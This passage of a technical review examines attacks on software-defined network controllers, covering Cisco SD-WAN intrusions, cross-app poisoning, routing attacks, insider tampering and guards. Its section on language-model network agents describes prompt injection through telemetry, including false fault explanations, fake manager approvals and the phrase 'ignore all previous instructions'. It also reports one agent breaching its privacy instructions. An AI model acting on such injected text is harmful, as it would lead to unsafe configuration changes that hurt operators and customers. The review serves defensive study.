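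The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical vulnerability affecting Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN* describes a flaw in how the network's components authenticate one another, not in machine learning. The flaw let an outsider obtain administrative privileges without logging in, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.

Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, traced the activity back to 2023. The NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, said only that it had lasted "over a year". The fullest account of what the intruders did is the *Cisco SD-WAN Threat Hunt Guide* (ACSC, 2026), led by Australia's cyber security centre and endorsed by agencies from four other countries. The intruders added their own device, which the network accepted as a trusted component. They later gained root access (complete control) on a controller by temporarily returning it to an older software version with a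 known weakness. They also created accounts that resembled existing ones.

To hide all this, they wiped login records and command histories, deleted database entries that mentioned their device, and switched off a network interface that sent logs to an outside server.

The joint advisory, NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), reports root access and long-term persistence but does not mention disrupted traffic. The hunt guide's overview of the intruders' techniques does not mention it either. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN* (2026) warns that the access enables "unauthorised control of network traffic", but this describes a possible effect, not an observed one. Investigators found no activity outside the SD-WAN components. That is weak evidence that the intruders left traffic alone, because an intruder can use the controller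 to divert traffic without touching any other system, and many logs were gone.

The attacks continued after the disclosure. In March, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, added required actions and a reporting duty to its emergency directive for federal agencies. The same month, after a research group published working attack code for three other flaws, intruders began exploiting those flaws in managers that had not received Cisco's February updates. Cisco Talos counted ten clusters of this activity. Some intruders mined cryptocurrency on the machines, and one tried to steal the keys that protect the manager's programming interface.

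The original intruders also exploited a second authentication flaw and tried to change settings in NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network devices. According to ITPro's *Security agencies issue warning over critical Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN vulnerability*, access to NETCONF would let an attacker alter the configuration of the whole SD-WAN. This attempt is the closest thing to altered routing in these accounts, and Talos does not report that it affected traffic.

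*Cisco Vulnerability Exploited Months Before Disclosure, Google Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had been using another flaw in the manager since March, though Cisco disclosed it only in June. On 30 September, Cisco announced another authentication bypass, which gave outsiders administrator access to the manager's programming interface. *Critical Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Zero-Day Under Active Exploitation* (Palmer, 2026) reported the next day that attackers were already exploiting it.

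Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026), published on 28 October, gives the most detailed evidence of what an intruder wanted. It describes malware that a different group had installed through the flaw disclosed in February. The malware runs inside the controller's processes, reads control messages after the controller has decrypted them, and collects the encryption keys of a preselected list of devices. The targets included satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research. Talos found that the group's infrastructure overlapped considerably with a relay network used by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to China.

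Someone with those keys who could also capture the encrypted traffic could probably read it. No route would have to change and no link would become busier, so traffic measurements would show nothing unusual.

### Cross-app poisoning

An attacker can sometimes change routes without root access or even permission to install a rule. An SDN controller runs separate applications for tasks such as monitoring, security and routing, and these applications share data about the network. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* describes cross-app poisoning, in which an application with few privileges alters the shared data so that a more privileged one takes a harmful action.

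On the two-path network, a monitoring application might have permission to record link measurements but not to install flow rules. If it falsely records that the second path has lost most of its capacity, the routing application overloads the first path. Both applications have stayed within their permissions. The controller logs the routing application as the source of the bad rules, so an investigator might start by examining the wrong program.

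The attacker may not need an application, because the controller also reports to its applications any packets that match no rule, and a host can craft such packets to influence a trusted application. According to the review, conventional analysis tools often miss such faults because they examine one component at a time, while the faults arise from interactions between components.

A learned routing application is vulnerable to manipulation because it reads so much shared data. Any application that can write one of the demand figures in DOTE's input can influence the routes, and the effect can last after the false reports stop.

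One possible defence is to tag each piece of data with the application that wrote it, then block any rule that depends on data from an untrusted source. This works well for a simple policy such as "use the path with more free capacity", which depends on two figures. In a typical neural network, nearly every output depends on every input, so one untrusted figure would cause nearly every route to be blocked and the router would stop working. The operator would then have to use a cruder defence and let only a few trusted programs write the data that the router reads.

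### How much damage hijacked nodes can do

An attacker who takes over a few switches has less power than one who holds the controller. Wu and Modiano (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Routing Attack on Network Overload*, worked out how much an attacker can achieve by misdirecting traffic at hijacked switches. In their model, traffic flows from one source to one destination. The attacker chooses how the hijacked nodes divide their traffic among their outgoing links, while the other nodes keep their usual splits.

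The no-loss throughput is the highest rate at which traffic can enter the network without overloading any link. If $g_e$ is the fraction of the entering traffic that the routes send over link $e$, and $c_e$ is that link's capacity, the no-loss throughput is

$$\lambda^* = \min_e \frac{c_e}{g_e}$$

This equals 1 divided by the MLU that one unit of traffic would produce.

In a small example adapted from one of theirs, traffic enters at A, which sends half to B and half to C. B passes everything to D, while C can use either D or E. The link from D to the destination can carry 3 units, the link from E can carry 1, and all other links have ample capacity. If C splits its traffic evenly, three quarters of the total goes through D and one quarter through E, so the no-loss throughput is 4 units.

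Now an attacker hijacks C. If C sends everything to E, half of the total has to cross a link with a capacity of 1, and the no-loss throughput falls to 2. If C sends everything to D instead, it falls only to 3. The first choice is therefore worse by this measure, but the amount of traffic lost depends on how much is entering:

| Traffic entering | Lost if C splits evenly | Lost if C sends all to E | Lost if C sends all to D |
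|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

An attacker causes the largest loss by choosing E below 4 units and D above 4 units. At 10 units, the network is so overloaded that hijacking C adds only 1 unit to a loss of 6.

Wu and Modiano prove that an attacker can minimise the no-loss throughput by making each hijacked node send all its traffic to a single neighbour, as C does here. An attacker who knows the whole network can find the best neighbours quickly, even when many nodes are involved. An attacker who knows only the part of the network downstream of the hijacked nodes can still find an attack that leaves at most twice the no-loss throughput that the best attack would leave, so keeping the rest of the network secret gives limited protection.

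Coordination matters more. If each hijacked node chooses separately, using a simpler method from the same paper, the attack can be much weaker. In a network built to show this, three nodes choosing separately leave the no-loss throughput about eight times as high as a coordinated attack would.

Finding the attack that loses the most traffic at a given rate and choosing which nodes to hijack are both NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that solves either problem exactly for every network. This offers operators little protection, because Wu and Modiano also give fast approximate methods. Operators can use the same methods to decide which nodes to protect first.

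Extreme splits are easy to notice, so a careful attacker might stay within the normal range. If C had to send between 30% and 70% of its traffic to each neighbour, the worst no-loss throughput in the example would be about 2.9 instead of 2.

An attacker who hijacks the controller in effect hijacks every node at once. In the example, the attacker could make A send all its traffic to C and C send it all to E, which would cut the no-loss throughput to 1, a quarter of its original value. But these limits apply only if the attacker keeps forwarding traffic. The model does not let hijacked nodes discard packets, while a real intruder can order the switches to do so. The model also covers only one source and one destination under fixed conditions, so it does not account for an uncompromised controller that could detect C's behaviour and route traffic around it.

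### Misuse by insiders

An employee with permission to tune a learned controller can harm a customer without changing a flow rule. The examples here show how this could happen, but not how often it does.

The reward is the most direct target. A 10 Gbit/s link might serve two customers who each offer 6 Gbit/s of traffic, under a policy whose reward is the weighted sum of the traffic delivered for each customer. If both weights are 1, every split that fills the link earns the same reward. If an insider raises the first customer's weight to 1.01, the best policy delivers all 6 Gbit/s of that customer's traffic and only 4 Gbit/s of the other's. A 1% change in one weight can thus deprive the second customer of a third of its traffic, although a trained policy may not follow its reward so exactly.

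An insider can do similar damage by changing a threshold. They might raise the minimum value at which the admission controller accepts a request, but only for one type of customer. The refusals would look like a sensible policy of holding capacity for more valuable requests. If the insider also raises the alarm threshold for packet loss from 1% to 5%, a customer can lose 4% of its packets without triggering the alarm.

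An insider can mislead a model by deleting training data, even if every remaining record is true. FIGRET gives volatile traffic the most protection, so if an insider deletes the days when one customer's traffic surged, the retrained router protects that customer less. A search for false records would not detect the deletion, so a reviewer would have to ask why some days are missing.

Changing a customer's priority class requires no retraining. If the policy reads each customer's class from a table, moving a customer from the top class to the bottom one immediately changes how the controller treats that customer. The model file, and therefore its hash, stays the same.

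### A changed rule and a changed weight file

A flow rule that discards a named customer's packets is short, and a reviewer who knows the network can see what it does. The reviewer can also compare the new rules with the old ones and ask the reason for each change. Thousands of rules are harder to review, since two harmless-looking rules on different switches can form a loop, but software can trace a packet through the rules and show where it goes.

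A weight file contains nothing comparable that a person can read. In a DOTE-like router for a network of 100 nodes, an input of twelve traffic matrices contains 118,800 demands between different nodes. Connecting each demand to a first layer of 128 neurons takes about 15 million weights, and no single weight represents a customer or a path. Ordinary retraining changes most of the weights slightly, so the old and new files differ in millions of places whether or not anyone has tampered with the weights.

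The reviewer can instead read what went into the training, including the reward, the thresholds, the code and the list of training data. The weight of 1.01 is visible there. A second person can then retrain the model from the approved materials and compare the result with the submitted file. An exact match requires the same random choices and compatible hardware. Without them, the reviewer has to compare how the two models route the same traffic.

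That comparison should report results for each customer. On the link shared by two customers, the total delivered is 10 Gbit/s before and after the change, so a test that measured only the total or the MLU would show no difference. A test that reports each customer's results can still miss a backdoor.

### Permissions, approvals and logs

Least privilege means giving each program or person only the permissions their work requires. It would stop a monitoring application from installing flow rules, but it prevents cross-app poisoning only if the operator also restricts who can write shared data. The five controllers vulnerable to the Marionette attack did not restrict who could override the rules for link discovery.

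Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. According to The Hacker News' *Arista Warns of Critical VeloCloud SQL Injection Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks* (2026), attackers were exploiting a flaw in another vendor's SD-WAN management software that gave logged-in users full operator privileges. The Cisco intruders did not need to log in. ACSC therefore recommends firewalls outside the controller that let only known administrators' machines reach the management interfaces. It also recommends separate encryption keys for each pair of sites, which should reduce how much traffic one stolen key exposes.

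Separation of duties requires one person to propose a change and another to approve it. An employee who wanted to adjust the reward would then have to persuade or mislead a colleague. The person who trains a model should not be able to approve it, change the tests or edit the training record. Small operators may lack the staff for this, and an engineer dealing with an outage at night may not be able to wait for approval. A temporary permission that triggers a later review would cover most such emergencies. Separation of duties does not stop an intruder with root access, who can change the controller without using the approval system.

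Independent logs are the best-supported of these defences, because the Cisco investigations showed both how useful logs are and how intruders attack them. ACSC advises that system logs are enough to detect the compromise if the operator forwards them to a separate machine. In one ACSC example, the genuine manager appears 204 times in the connection records and a suspect device only 3 times, so searching for rare entries reveals the suspect device. Cisco Talos lists unusually small or missing logs among the warning signs.

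Because the intruders tend to cut off log forwarding, the machine that receives the logs should raise an alarm when a controller stops sending them. The same problem affects ordinary routers. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes intruders who captured traffic and suppressed the telemetry that defenders relied on.

For a learned controller, the separate machine should also store each model's hash, inputs and proposed routes. If it reads the installed rules directly from the switches, it can detect when the controller records one set of routes but installs another. A different team has to run this machine, or an insider who administers the controller could delete the evidence there too. Logs do not prevent harm, and they help only if someone examines them.

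Requiring approval for changes to the controller's objectives is the defence aimed most directly at insider misuse. Any change to reward weights, admission thresholds, priority classes or the choice of training data would need a written reason and a second signature. Before approving a change, the reviewer would run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and list the customers who get worse service. In the example of two customers sharing a link, if the old policy had divided the link evenly, the list would show one customer falling from 5 Gbit/s to 4.

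The Cisco advisories concern conventional controllers and provide no evidence on whether such approvals would work for a learned one. Approval also fails when the company itself wants to degrade a customer's service, because the managers responsible for the change are the ones who approve it. The customer can still measure its own delay and loss and compare them with the contract. A regulator or outside auditor with access to the objectives and the independent logs could then check whether the company degraded the service deliberately.

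## Language models that configure networks

The routers and admission controllers described so far take numbers as input and produce numbers as output. A language model works with text, so it can also use an operator's written request, an error log or a contract. Such models translate an operator's stated aim into flow rules, diagnose faults and apply repairs, or choose routes directly.

The possible failures depend on the model's role. Suppose the operator of the two-path network asks a model to keep backups off the first path during the day. If the model writes a rule that keeps all traffic off that path, the second path receives 12 Gbit/s and its utilisation reaches 1.2. A model that diagnoses faults could cause the same overload by misdiagnosing the first path as failing and shutting it down. It can also do other damage, since repairs may include installing software or changing security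 settings. A model that chooses routes directly can split traffic badly or respond so slowly that the traffic has already changed.

### How much authority the models have

The survey of network automation by Zhang and colleagues rates systems by their autonomy, from level 0, where people choose and approve every substantive action, to level 4, where the network runs without human control. Of the 15 listed systems built around a language model, 14 are at level 0 or 1, where a person has to approve any change. They include NetAssistant and BiAn, which help staff diagnose faults in production networks but leave repairs to people.

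The exception is Confucius, a level 2 system that carries out routine procedures within set limits. It has been in production for two years, with more than 60 applications. Any operation that could change the network must pass other checks before Confucius runs it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving language models direct, end-to-end authority over working networks.

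A language model can influence routes without installing them directly. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) proposes an SDN in which a language model adjusts the penalties that guide a learned controller. This gives the model power similar to that of an insider who can edit reward weights. The design assumes all telemetry is trustworthy and leaves tampering out of scope.

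The evidence of attacks on these agents comes from experiments with test applications, mock tools and emulated networks, not from incidents on working networks.

### Errors in translating requests

*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tests both steps of turning a request into a policy. The model first translates the request into a structured policy that states who may do what and under which conditions. It then checks whether the new policy conflicts with the network's standing security policies. The benchmark has 2,224 synthetic examples based on campus, company and wide-area networks.

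The translation score measures how many words a policy shares with a reference answer, so it does not show how often the policies were correct. General models given only instructions scored 0.10 to 0.13 out of 1, and those that could look up similar examples scored 0.53 to 0.57. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the task scored highest, with 0.86 in the results table but 0.67 in the text. A policy could score 0.86 and still contain a serious error. For example, "Deny guests access to the file server" and "Allow guests access to the file server" share six of their seven words, which gives that score.

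The models were worse at finding conflicts. Depending on the model and method, they missed 32 to 58% of violations, and the specially trained GPT-4.1 missed 57%. A much simpler classifier missed only 6%, though it also flagged 16% of harmless requests. The language models missed many violations because they lacked facts about the network. If a policy blocks a group called "dorms" and a request allows one particular machine, the model cannot detect the conflict without information that the machine belongs to the group.

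NetInspector gives the language model six fixed query tools. The model can use them to find out which machines belong to a group, what the shortest path is, which filtering devices lie on it, which access rule applies, what bandwidth limit is set, and whether two time periods overlap. Software rejects badly formed queries and accepts only two final answers, "conflict" or "safe". None of the tools changes the network, so a faulty model at this stage cannot install a rule of its own, though it can still approve a bad policy or block a good one.

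| Model | Violations missed, simple prompt | Violations missed, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 (39%) | 19 (4%) | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 (30%) | 53 (12%) | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 (33%) | 66 (15%) | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 (30%) | 84 (19%) | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 (16%) | 116 (27%) | 573 | 83 |

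The percentages here are shares of the benchmark's 437 violations. Zhang, Hu and Gu report a miss rate of about 3% for NetInspector, but only the best model comes close. Gemini missed more violations with the tools than without them, though it also raised far fewer false alarms. All five models are small, and larger current ones may do better.

Some of the benchmark's conflicts are also doubtful. One example in NetInspector's instructions treats a guaranteed minimum of 40 Mbit/s and a maximum of 60 Mbit/s as a conflict on a 100 Mbit/s link. If both limits apply to the same group, as in the paper's case study, the group never needs more than 60 Mbit/s, so there is no conflict.

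The check also compares the new policy with the standing policies, not with what the operator meant. If an operator asks to block guests from a server and the model blocks the laboratory instead, the policy passes unless a standing policy guarantees the laboratory's access. Because NetInspector compares policies in pairs, it can also miss problems that appear only when three or more are combined. For example, any two 4 Gbit/s reservations fit on a 10 Gbit/s link, but three need 12 Gbit/s.

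### Text inside telemetry

A language model that diagnoses faults has to read error messages. If somebody wrote "the first path is faulty, shut it down" in one, the model may treat the sentence as an instruction or as a true explanation of the fault. A numeric router such as DOTE reads every field as a value. False figures can mislead it, but this sentence would not affect it because error messages are not part of its input.

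This gives outsiders a new way to attack, because logs often contain text that users typed. For example, when somebody tries to log in with a username that does not exist, the application may record that name in an error message. The attacker does not need to access the telemetry system or falsify any measurement.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security 2026) tested this attack on IT operations agents that managed three cloud applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. The agents did not control SDN routers, so the results show how agents respond to false text but not how much traffic a network would lose.

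The attacker sends faulty requests containing a false explanation of a fault and a harmful repair that seems to follow from it. The application writes this text into its telemetry. The burst of errors sets off an alert, so the agent investigates and finds the false explanation.

Pasquini and colleagues tried to induce three kinds of repair. The first added a malicious source of software packages, which would let the attacker install any program. The second replaced a service with an older version with known security flaws. The third weakened a security setting, for instance by switching health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections.

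The attack succeeded in about 90% of 180 trials, which covered two agent designs and two models. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the more capable GPT-4.1. Both models are old, and current ones might resist better. The hotel service was the hardest target, at 82%, because the attacker's text reached its telemetry only inside web addresses, which garbled it.

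Cruder attacks using ten standard phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions", all failed, even on the configuration that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. A false explanation is harder for the agent to reject because its job is to find an explanation. Of the three products tested that screen for hidden instructions, two detected none of the false-explanation attacks and the third detected 15%.

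Human approval may not help much either. The agents often added correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software, to the false diagnosis. An engineer who checked those details would find them accurate and might then trust the diagnosis.

### Removing untrusted text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During setup, it sends a marker word through every public input it can find and records which telemetry entries contain the word, and where. It then builds a template for each of these entries. During operation, it replaces the text in those places with a neutral label such as "User#12".

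The defence blocked every attack in a repeat of the experiments. It also did little harm to ordinary diagnosis in a small test, where an agent solved 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it.

AIOpsShield can miss inputs the setup phase did not find, or telemetry too irregular to match a template. It does not cover text from other sources, such as a malicious tool the agent uses. In an SDN, a compromised switch could write false text into fields that no outside user can reach, so the marker word would never appear there. The defence also leaves false measurements unchanged.

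### Fake approvals in network operations

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on network operations. It tested three small language models by giving them a legitimate task together with a ticket, alert, log or similar document. The document contained either a direct instruction to break the rules or something more plausible, such as a claim that a manager had already approved a change. The models then chose one of six mock tools, including one that changes a configuration.

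Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Direct instructions succeeded 67.5% of the time, while more plausible texts succeeded 97.5%.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Genuinely approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
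| Block all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 100% |

Safety instructions reduced the rate of unsafe actions to 3.75% for Llama 3.1 but only to 63.75% for Qwen 2.5, so an operator cannot assume that instructions tested on one model will protect another.

The last defence checks each change against a separate approval record and requires the device, the tool and the exact change to match. Its perfect result follows largely from the design, since none of the attacks had a genuine approval and the attacker could not edit the record. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the defence would fail if an intruder altered the record.

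### Choosing routes directly

In *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*, Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026) let language models run an emulated internet in which each network had its own agent. The agents chose routes themselves, although the system was not an SDN.

In one test, an internet provider could send traffic through a cheap supplier or an expensive one. The expensive supplier ignored the busiest 10% of measurements when it calculated the monthly bill, so about three days of heavy traffic a month were free. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 inferred this from the written contract, sent short peaks through the expensive supplier, and moved the traffic back to the cheap one when one peak lasted for days. GLM 5.2 began the same way but misjudged the billing once the free allowance ran out, and Qwen 2.5 switched between suppliers for no apparent reason.

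Another test recreated a 2022 attack in which a small network falsely announced a route to addresses belonging to Amazon's cloud service. Three of the models rejected the announcement, partly because Amazon's agent denied authorising it. Qwen accepted the announcement because it had passed a standard cryptographic check.

The agents also made mistakes when nobody was attacking. When harmless requests from one customer overloaded a web server, GLM misclassified them as an attack and identified the customer to others, violating its privacy instructions. Pereira and colleagues say that such a system is not ready to deploy, because the agents are costly, unpredictable and open to manipulation, and would have to cooperate with agents they cannot trust.

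Speed is another obstacle. In *SoK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 139 groups of papers on network decisions made from written requests or stated aims. Fifty included claims that a system was fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but only four of these included measurements that supported the claim. In one of the review's own tests, every decision met a 10-second limit when requests came one at a time. At about five requests a second, a queue built up and every decision missed the limit.

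A model may also fail to give a usable answer. In *Autonomy in Check* (2026), a language model made 473 decisions about security at the edge of a network. Only 51 were usable requests, and fixed checks rejected 38 of those. The software treated the other 422 as instructions to do nothing. Doing nothing is usually safer than taking a wrong action, but a router that did nothing would keep using old routes while the traffic changed.

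### Mistranslation, manipulation or misuse

A flow rule that drops all of one customer's traffic may result from ordinary error, manipulation or misuse. In the case of error, the operator asked the model to slow the customer's traffic, and the model mistranslated the request. In the case of manipulation, the operator asked the model to repair a fault, and an attacker's text in a log led the model to identify the customer as the cause. In the case of misuse, the operator asked the model to cut the customer off for competing with the company's own service, and the model did so.

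To tell these apart, the investigator needs the original request, everything the model read and the rule it produced. If the request and the rule match, the investigator checks whether the operator was entitled to make the request. If they do not match, the investigator can run the request again without the outside text. If the bad rule disappears, that text probably caused it, but the test needs several runs because language models can answer the same question differently each time. The investigator also has to find out who wrote the text, because an outdated manual written in good faith can mislead a model too.

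Each defence addresses only some of these failures. AIOpsShield removes an attacker's text but cannot correct a mistranslation. NetInspector is designed for an honest operator who makes mistakes, and would stop an illegitimate request only if it conflicted with a standing policy, such as one protecting that customer. A check against approval records can stop both a manipulated agent and a mistranslated change, but only if someone approved the exact configuration and not just the wording of the request. It would still allow an illegitimate change that a manager had approved.

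## Checks on routes and admissions before they take effect

An 11-and-1 split may come from a mistranslated request, a blind spot or an intruder, but it does no harm until the switches install it. A guard is a separate check that can block or correct a controller's decision before it takes effect, so it can prevent the overload without identifying the cause.

### A supervisor for the controller

Meier and colleagues proposed such a design, which they compare to a driver with a supervisor. The driver is the program that reacts to traffic. It reports its view of the network, such as how congested the paths are, to a supervisor that has a model of plausible network behaviour. The supervisor estimates the risk that somebody is feeding the driver false inputs, then sends back the range of states the driver may move the network into next.

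On the two-path network, the supervisor might forbid any split that puts more than 9 Gbit/s on one path. The policy could then choose anything between 9-and-3 and 3-and-9, but not 11-and-1. A narrow range limits the damage from a bad policy, but it can also keep a good policy from choosing the best split. If the second path's capacity fell to 2 Gbit/s, the only split that loses no traffic would be 10-and-2, which the supervisor would forbid.

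The driver slows down if every decision has to wait for the supervisor. Meier and colleagues suggest that the driver could make some decisions without waiting, but they do not say which ones, and they did not build the system or measure the delay. CrossCheck, the input checker that Krentsel and colleagues ran alongside a cloud network, gives some idea of the delay. It takes about 10 seconds, or 3% of a five-minute control cycle, and can run while the controller computes routes. The same delay would be far too long for Blink, which is meant to reroute immediately.

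### Verifying flow rules

Operators already use software that checks where a set of rules would send packets. Krentsel and colleagues name Batfish and header space analysis as two commercially successful methods.

Such software starts by modelling how the network forwards traffic. It groups packets that the switches treat alike, and works out where each switch would send each group. Write $T(h,p)$ for the header and port that a packet with header $h$ at port $p$ will have after its next hop. The software applies the proposed rules to a copy of this model, then follows each affected group from where it enters the network:

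$$(h,p)\;\to\;T(h,p)\;\to\;T(T(h,p))\;\to\;\dots$$

If the sequence returns to a header and port it has already visited, the packets are in a loop. If it stops before the destination, because a switch has no matching rule or discards the packets, the route has a dead end. If it reaches a port that belongs to another customer, the rules breach isolation. When a rule splits traffic, the software follows every branch.

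Suppose switch A sends a customer's packets through B to D, and switch C sends any such packets to A. The controller is about to change the route to A, C, D. The finished set of rules is sound, but if A changes before C, A sends packets to C and C sends them back. A check of the half-installed rules would find this loop, and the controller could avoid it by changing C first.

The 11-and-1 split passes all these tests. Both paths reach the exit, neither contains a loop, and no customer receives another's packets. The model includes where packets go but not how many, so it cannot be used to detect that one path would carry 1.1 times its capacity. To find the overload, the software must also multiply each split by the traffic matrix and compare the loads with the link capacities. The check then depends on demand figures, which may be false.

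### When switches do not follow the recorded rules

Verification also assumes that the switches follow the rules the controller has recorded. Operators can test this by fuzzing, or giving a program many unusual inputs to make it misbehave. *Learning-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Stateful SDN Controllers* (2024) explains that an SDN controller is hard to fuzz because it keeps a record of devices and links and exchanges sequences of messages with many switches. A fault may appear only after a particular sequence of messages.

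Diouf and Klein (2026), in *GapFuzz*, tested a cluster of three ONOS controllers managing one software switch. In such a cluster, a master controller installs each rule and then copies it to the backups. Their tool sent contradictory rules through the two backups, such as one forwarding certain packets to port 1 and another forwarding the same packets to port 2. An ordinary application with permission to install rules could do the same. The tool then compared the rule the controllers had recorded with what the switch would do to a packet.

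The two differed in 81.7% of 350 attempts, which overstates the mismatch rate because the tool could not represent the switch's action for three of the seven kinds of rule and counted a mismatch every time. For the other four kinds, the two differed in 136 of 200 attempts (68%), and in 132 of those the mismatch was still there 30 seconds later. A version of the tool that read the switch's ordinary rule table instead was much less effective, finding a mismatch in only 21.5% of attempts.

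The experiment covered one version of ONOS in an emulated network, so other controllers and hardware switches may behave differently. But it shows that an operator who checks rules before installation still has to test what the switch does with packets afterwards.

### Replacing an unsafe split with the nearest safe one

A guard that only rejects bad routes leaves the controller without new ones. Dinh, Pham and Leguay (2024), in *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking*, instead correct the policy's decision by as little as possible. In the notation used here for routing, their guard looks for

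$$x^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{x}\,\lVert x-x^{\text{policy}}\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{MLU}(x)\le 1,\;\; \sum_{p\in P_{st}}x_p=1,\;\; x_p\ge 0$$

The distance is the sum of the changes to all the split fractions. On the two-path network, the policy's output would send 11/12 of the traffic down the first path, which can carry at most 10/12. The nearest safe split sends 10/12 down the first path and 2/12 down the second. This prevents the loss but leaves the first path full, so any rise in traffic would overload it. If the guard limits the MLU to 0.9, the split becomes 9/12 and 3/12. At a limit of 0.6, only the even split is allowed, so the policy no longer affects the split. If more than 20 Gbit/s enters the network, no split is safe and some traffic has to wait or be lost.

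Dinh and colleagues solve this problem only approximately. Their program tries 450 random variations of the proposed split in each of up to 20 rounds and picks the closest safe one. If it finds none, it uses the variation with the lowest MLU. The search can miss a safe split, so the guarantee is weaker than the formula implies.

The simulation used the Abilene research network with six flows, each of which could use two paths. Without the guard, two reinforcement-learning methods overloaded links early in training. With it, the network carried all the traffic throughout training. The trained policies also stayed within capacity when tested without the guard, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much protection the guard would give against hostile traffic. One of the two methods also produced many delay peaks when the guard was on.

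For the better method, the guard increased the time for 100 decisions from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds. That is about 0.08 seconds per decision, which is negligible in a five-minute cycle, though these runs used graphics processors and a small network.

Conventional solvers need a similar correction. Bothra and colleagues stop their optimiser a little early to save time, so its result can slightly violate the limits. Before installing the result, they set negative rates to zero, reduce any allocation that exceeds demand, and trim the traffic on overloaded links.

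Trimming can waste capacity that a different split would use. If a guard scales the whole 11-and-1 split by 10/11 to fit the first path, it admits only 10.9 Gbit/s. Moving 1 Gbit/s to the other path would carry all 12. Using the layout of Google's B4 network, Mao and colleagues found that scaling routes afterwards gave significantly larger errors than building the capacity limits into the model. But a separate guard stays in place if an intruder replaces the model, which would remove any limits built into it.

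When a policy chooses from a list of options instead of setting fractions, the guard can remove unsafe options from the list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this an action mask. It also gives sample code for a simpler guard, which sends at least 55% of the traffic over a reliable link whenever measured delay or jitter (variation in delay) is high. This code does not check capacity, so if 12 Gbit/s enters and the reliable link can carry only 5 Gbit/s, the guard still sends at least 6.6 Gbit/s over that link. An attacker could trigger the guard by delaying the measured packets.

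### Rules drawn from past failures

The load guard works because the MLU can be calculated with a formula. Many other bad decisions have no such test, so Hè and colleagues derive rules for them from the failures that REGUARD's search finds. They compare the controller's decisions with those of the best hand-written method in the same scenario. If the hand-written method does much better, the program labels the controller's choice as too aggressive or too cautious. In unclear cases, it leaves the decision alone.

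A second program turns these labels into short rules, with thresholds taken from each measurement's range on normal traffic. One rule for Park, which assigns jobs to servers, applies when the job is in the smallest quarter by size, the load is uneven, slow Server 1 has a backlog, and fast Server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job. Other rules determine which servers are safe, and Park chooses among those. For Sage, which sets a sender's speed, the rules raise or lower its chosen action by a fixed step.

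| Controller | Worst-case gap removed by the first set of rules | Average gap before any rules | Average gap after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (video quality) | 85.0% | 4.84 (log scale) | 1.24 (log scale) |
| Sage (sending speed) | 80.0% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Park (server for each job) | 79.1% | 33.5% | 2.4% |

On normal traffic, the rules reduced the controllers' already small gaps by 19 to 36%, whereas retraining widened Park's gap by up to 81%. The rules are also quick to apply. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision and used 48 to 50% of that time with the rules, compared with 41% normally.

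In each round, Hè and colleagues reran the search on the protected controller, so the later rules cover some of the ways around the earlier ones. The main evaluation does not include a harder test, in which the attacker has read the rules. The rules are easy to read, which helps auditors but also helps such an attacker, who could submit jobs just above the size threshold in Park's rule. It is unknown whether another rule would catch those jobs.

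None of the three controllers chooses routes. An operator can already calculate whether a route overloads a link, so this method may be more useful for admission control, where the operator has no simple formula for identifying a wrongful refusal.

### Fallback routes

If a guard finds no acceptable correction, the network needs another source of routes. The simplest fallback is shortest-path routing, in which each link has a weight and traffic takes the path with the lowest total, as described in *No Traffic to Cry* (2026), a paper on saving energy by switching off links. It needs no demand data, but it can overload a popular link while others are idle. A conventional optimiser uses capacity much better but depends on the same demand and topology data as the learned router.

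Oblivious routing fixes the traffic splits in advance, for any traffic within set limits. Usubütün, Kodialam and colleagues, in *Oblivious Routing Using Learning Methods*, take these limits from the capacity of the connections through which traffic enters and leaves the network. If $R_i$ is the most that can enter at node $i$ and $C_i$ the most that can leave there, the guarantee covers every traffic matrix $D$ that satisfies

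$$\sum_{j} D_{i,j}\le R_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j} D_{j,i}\le C_i \qquad\text{for every node } i$$

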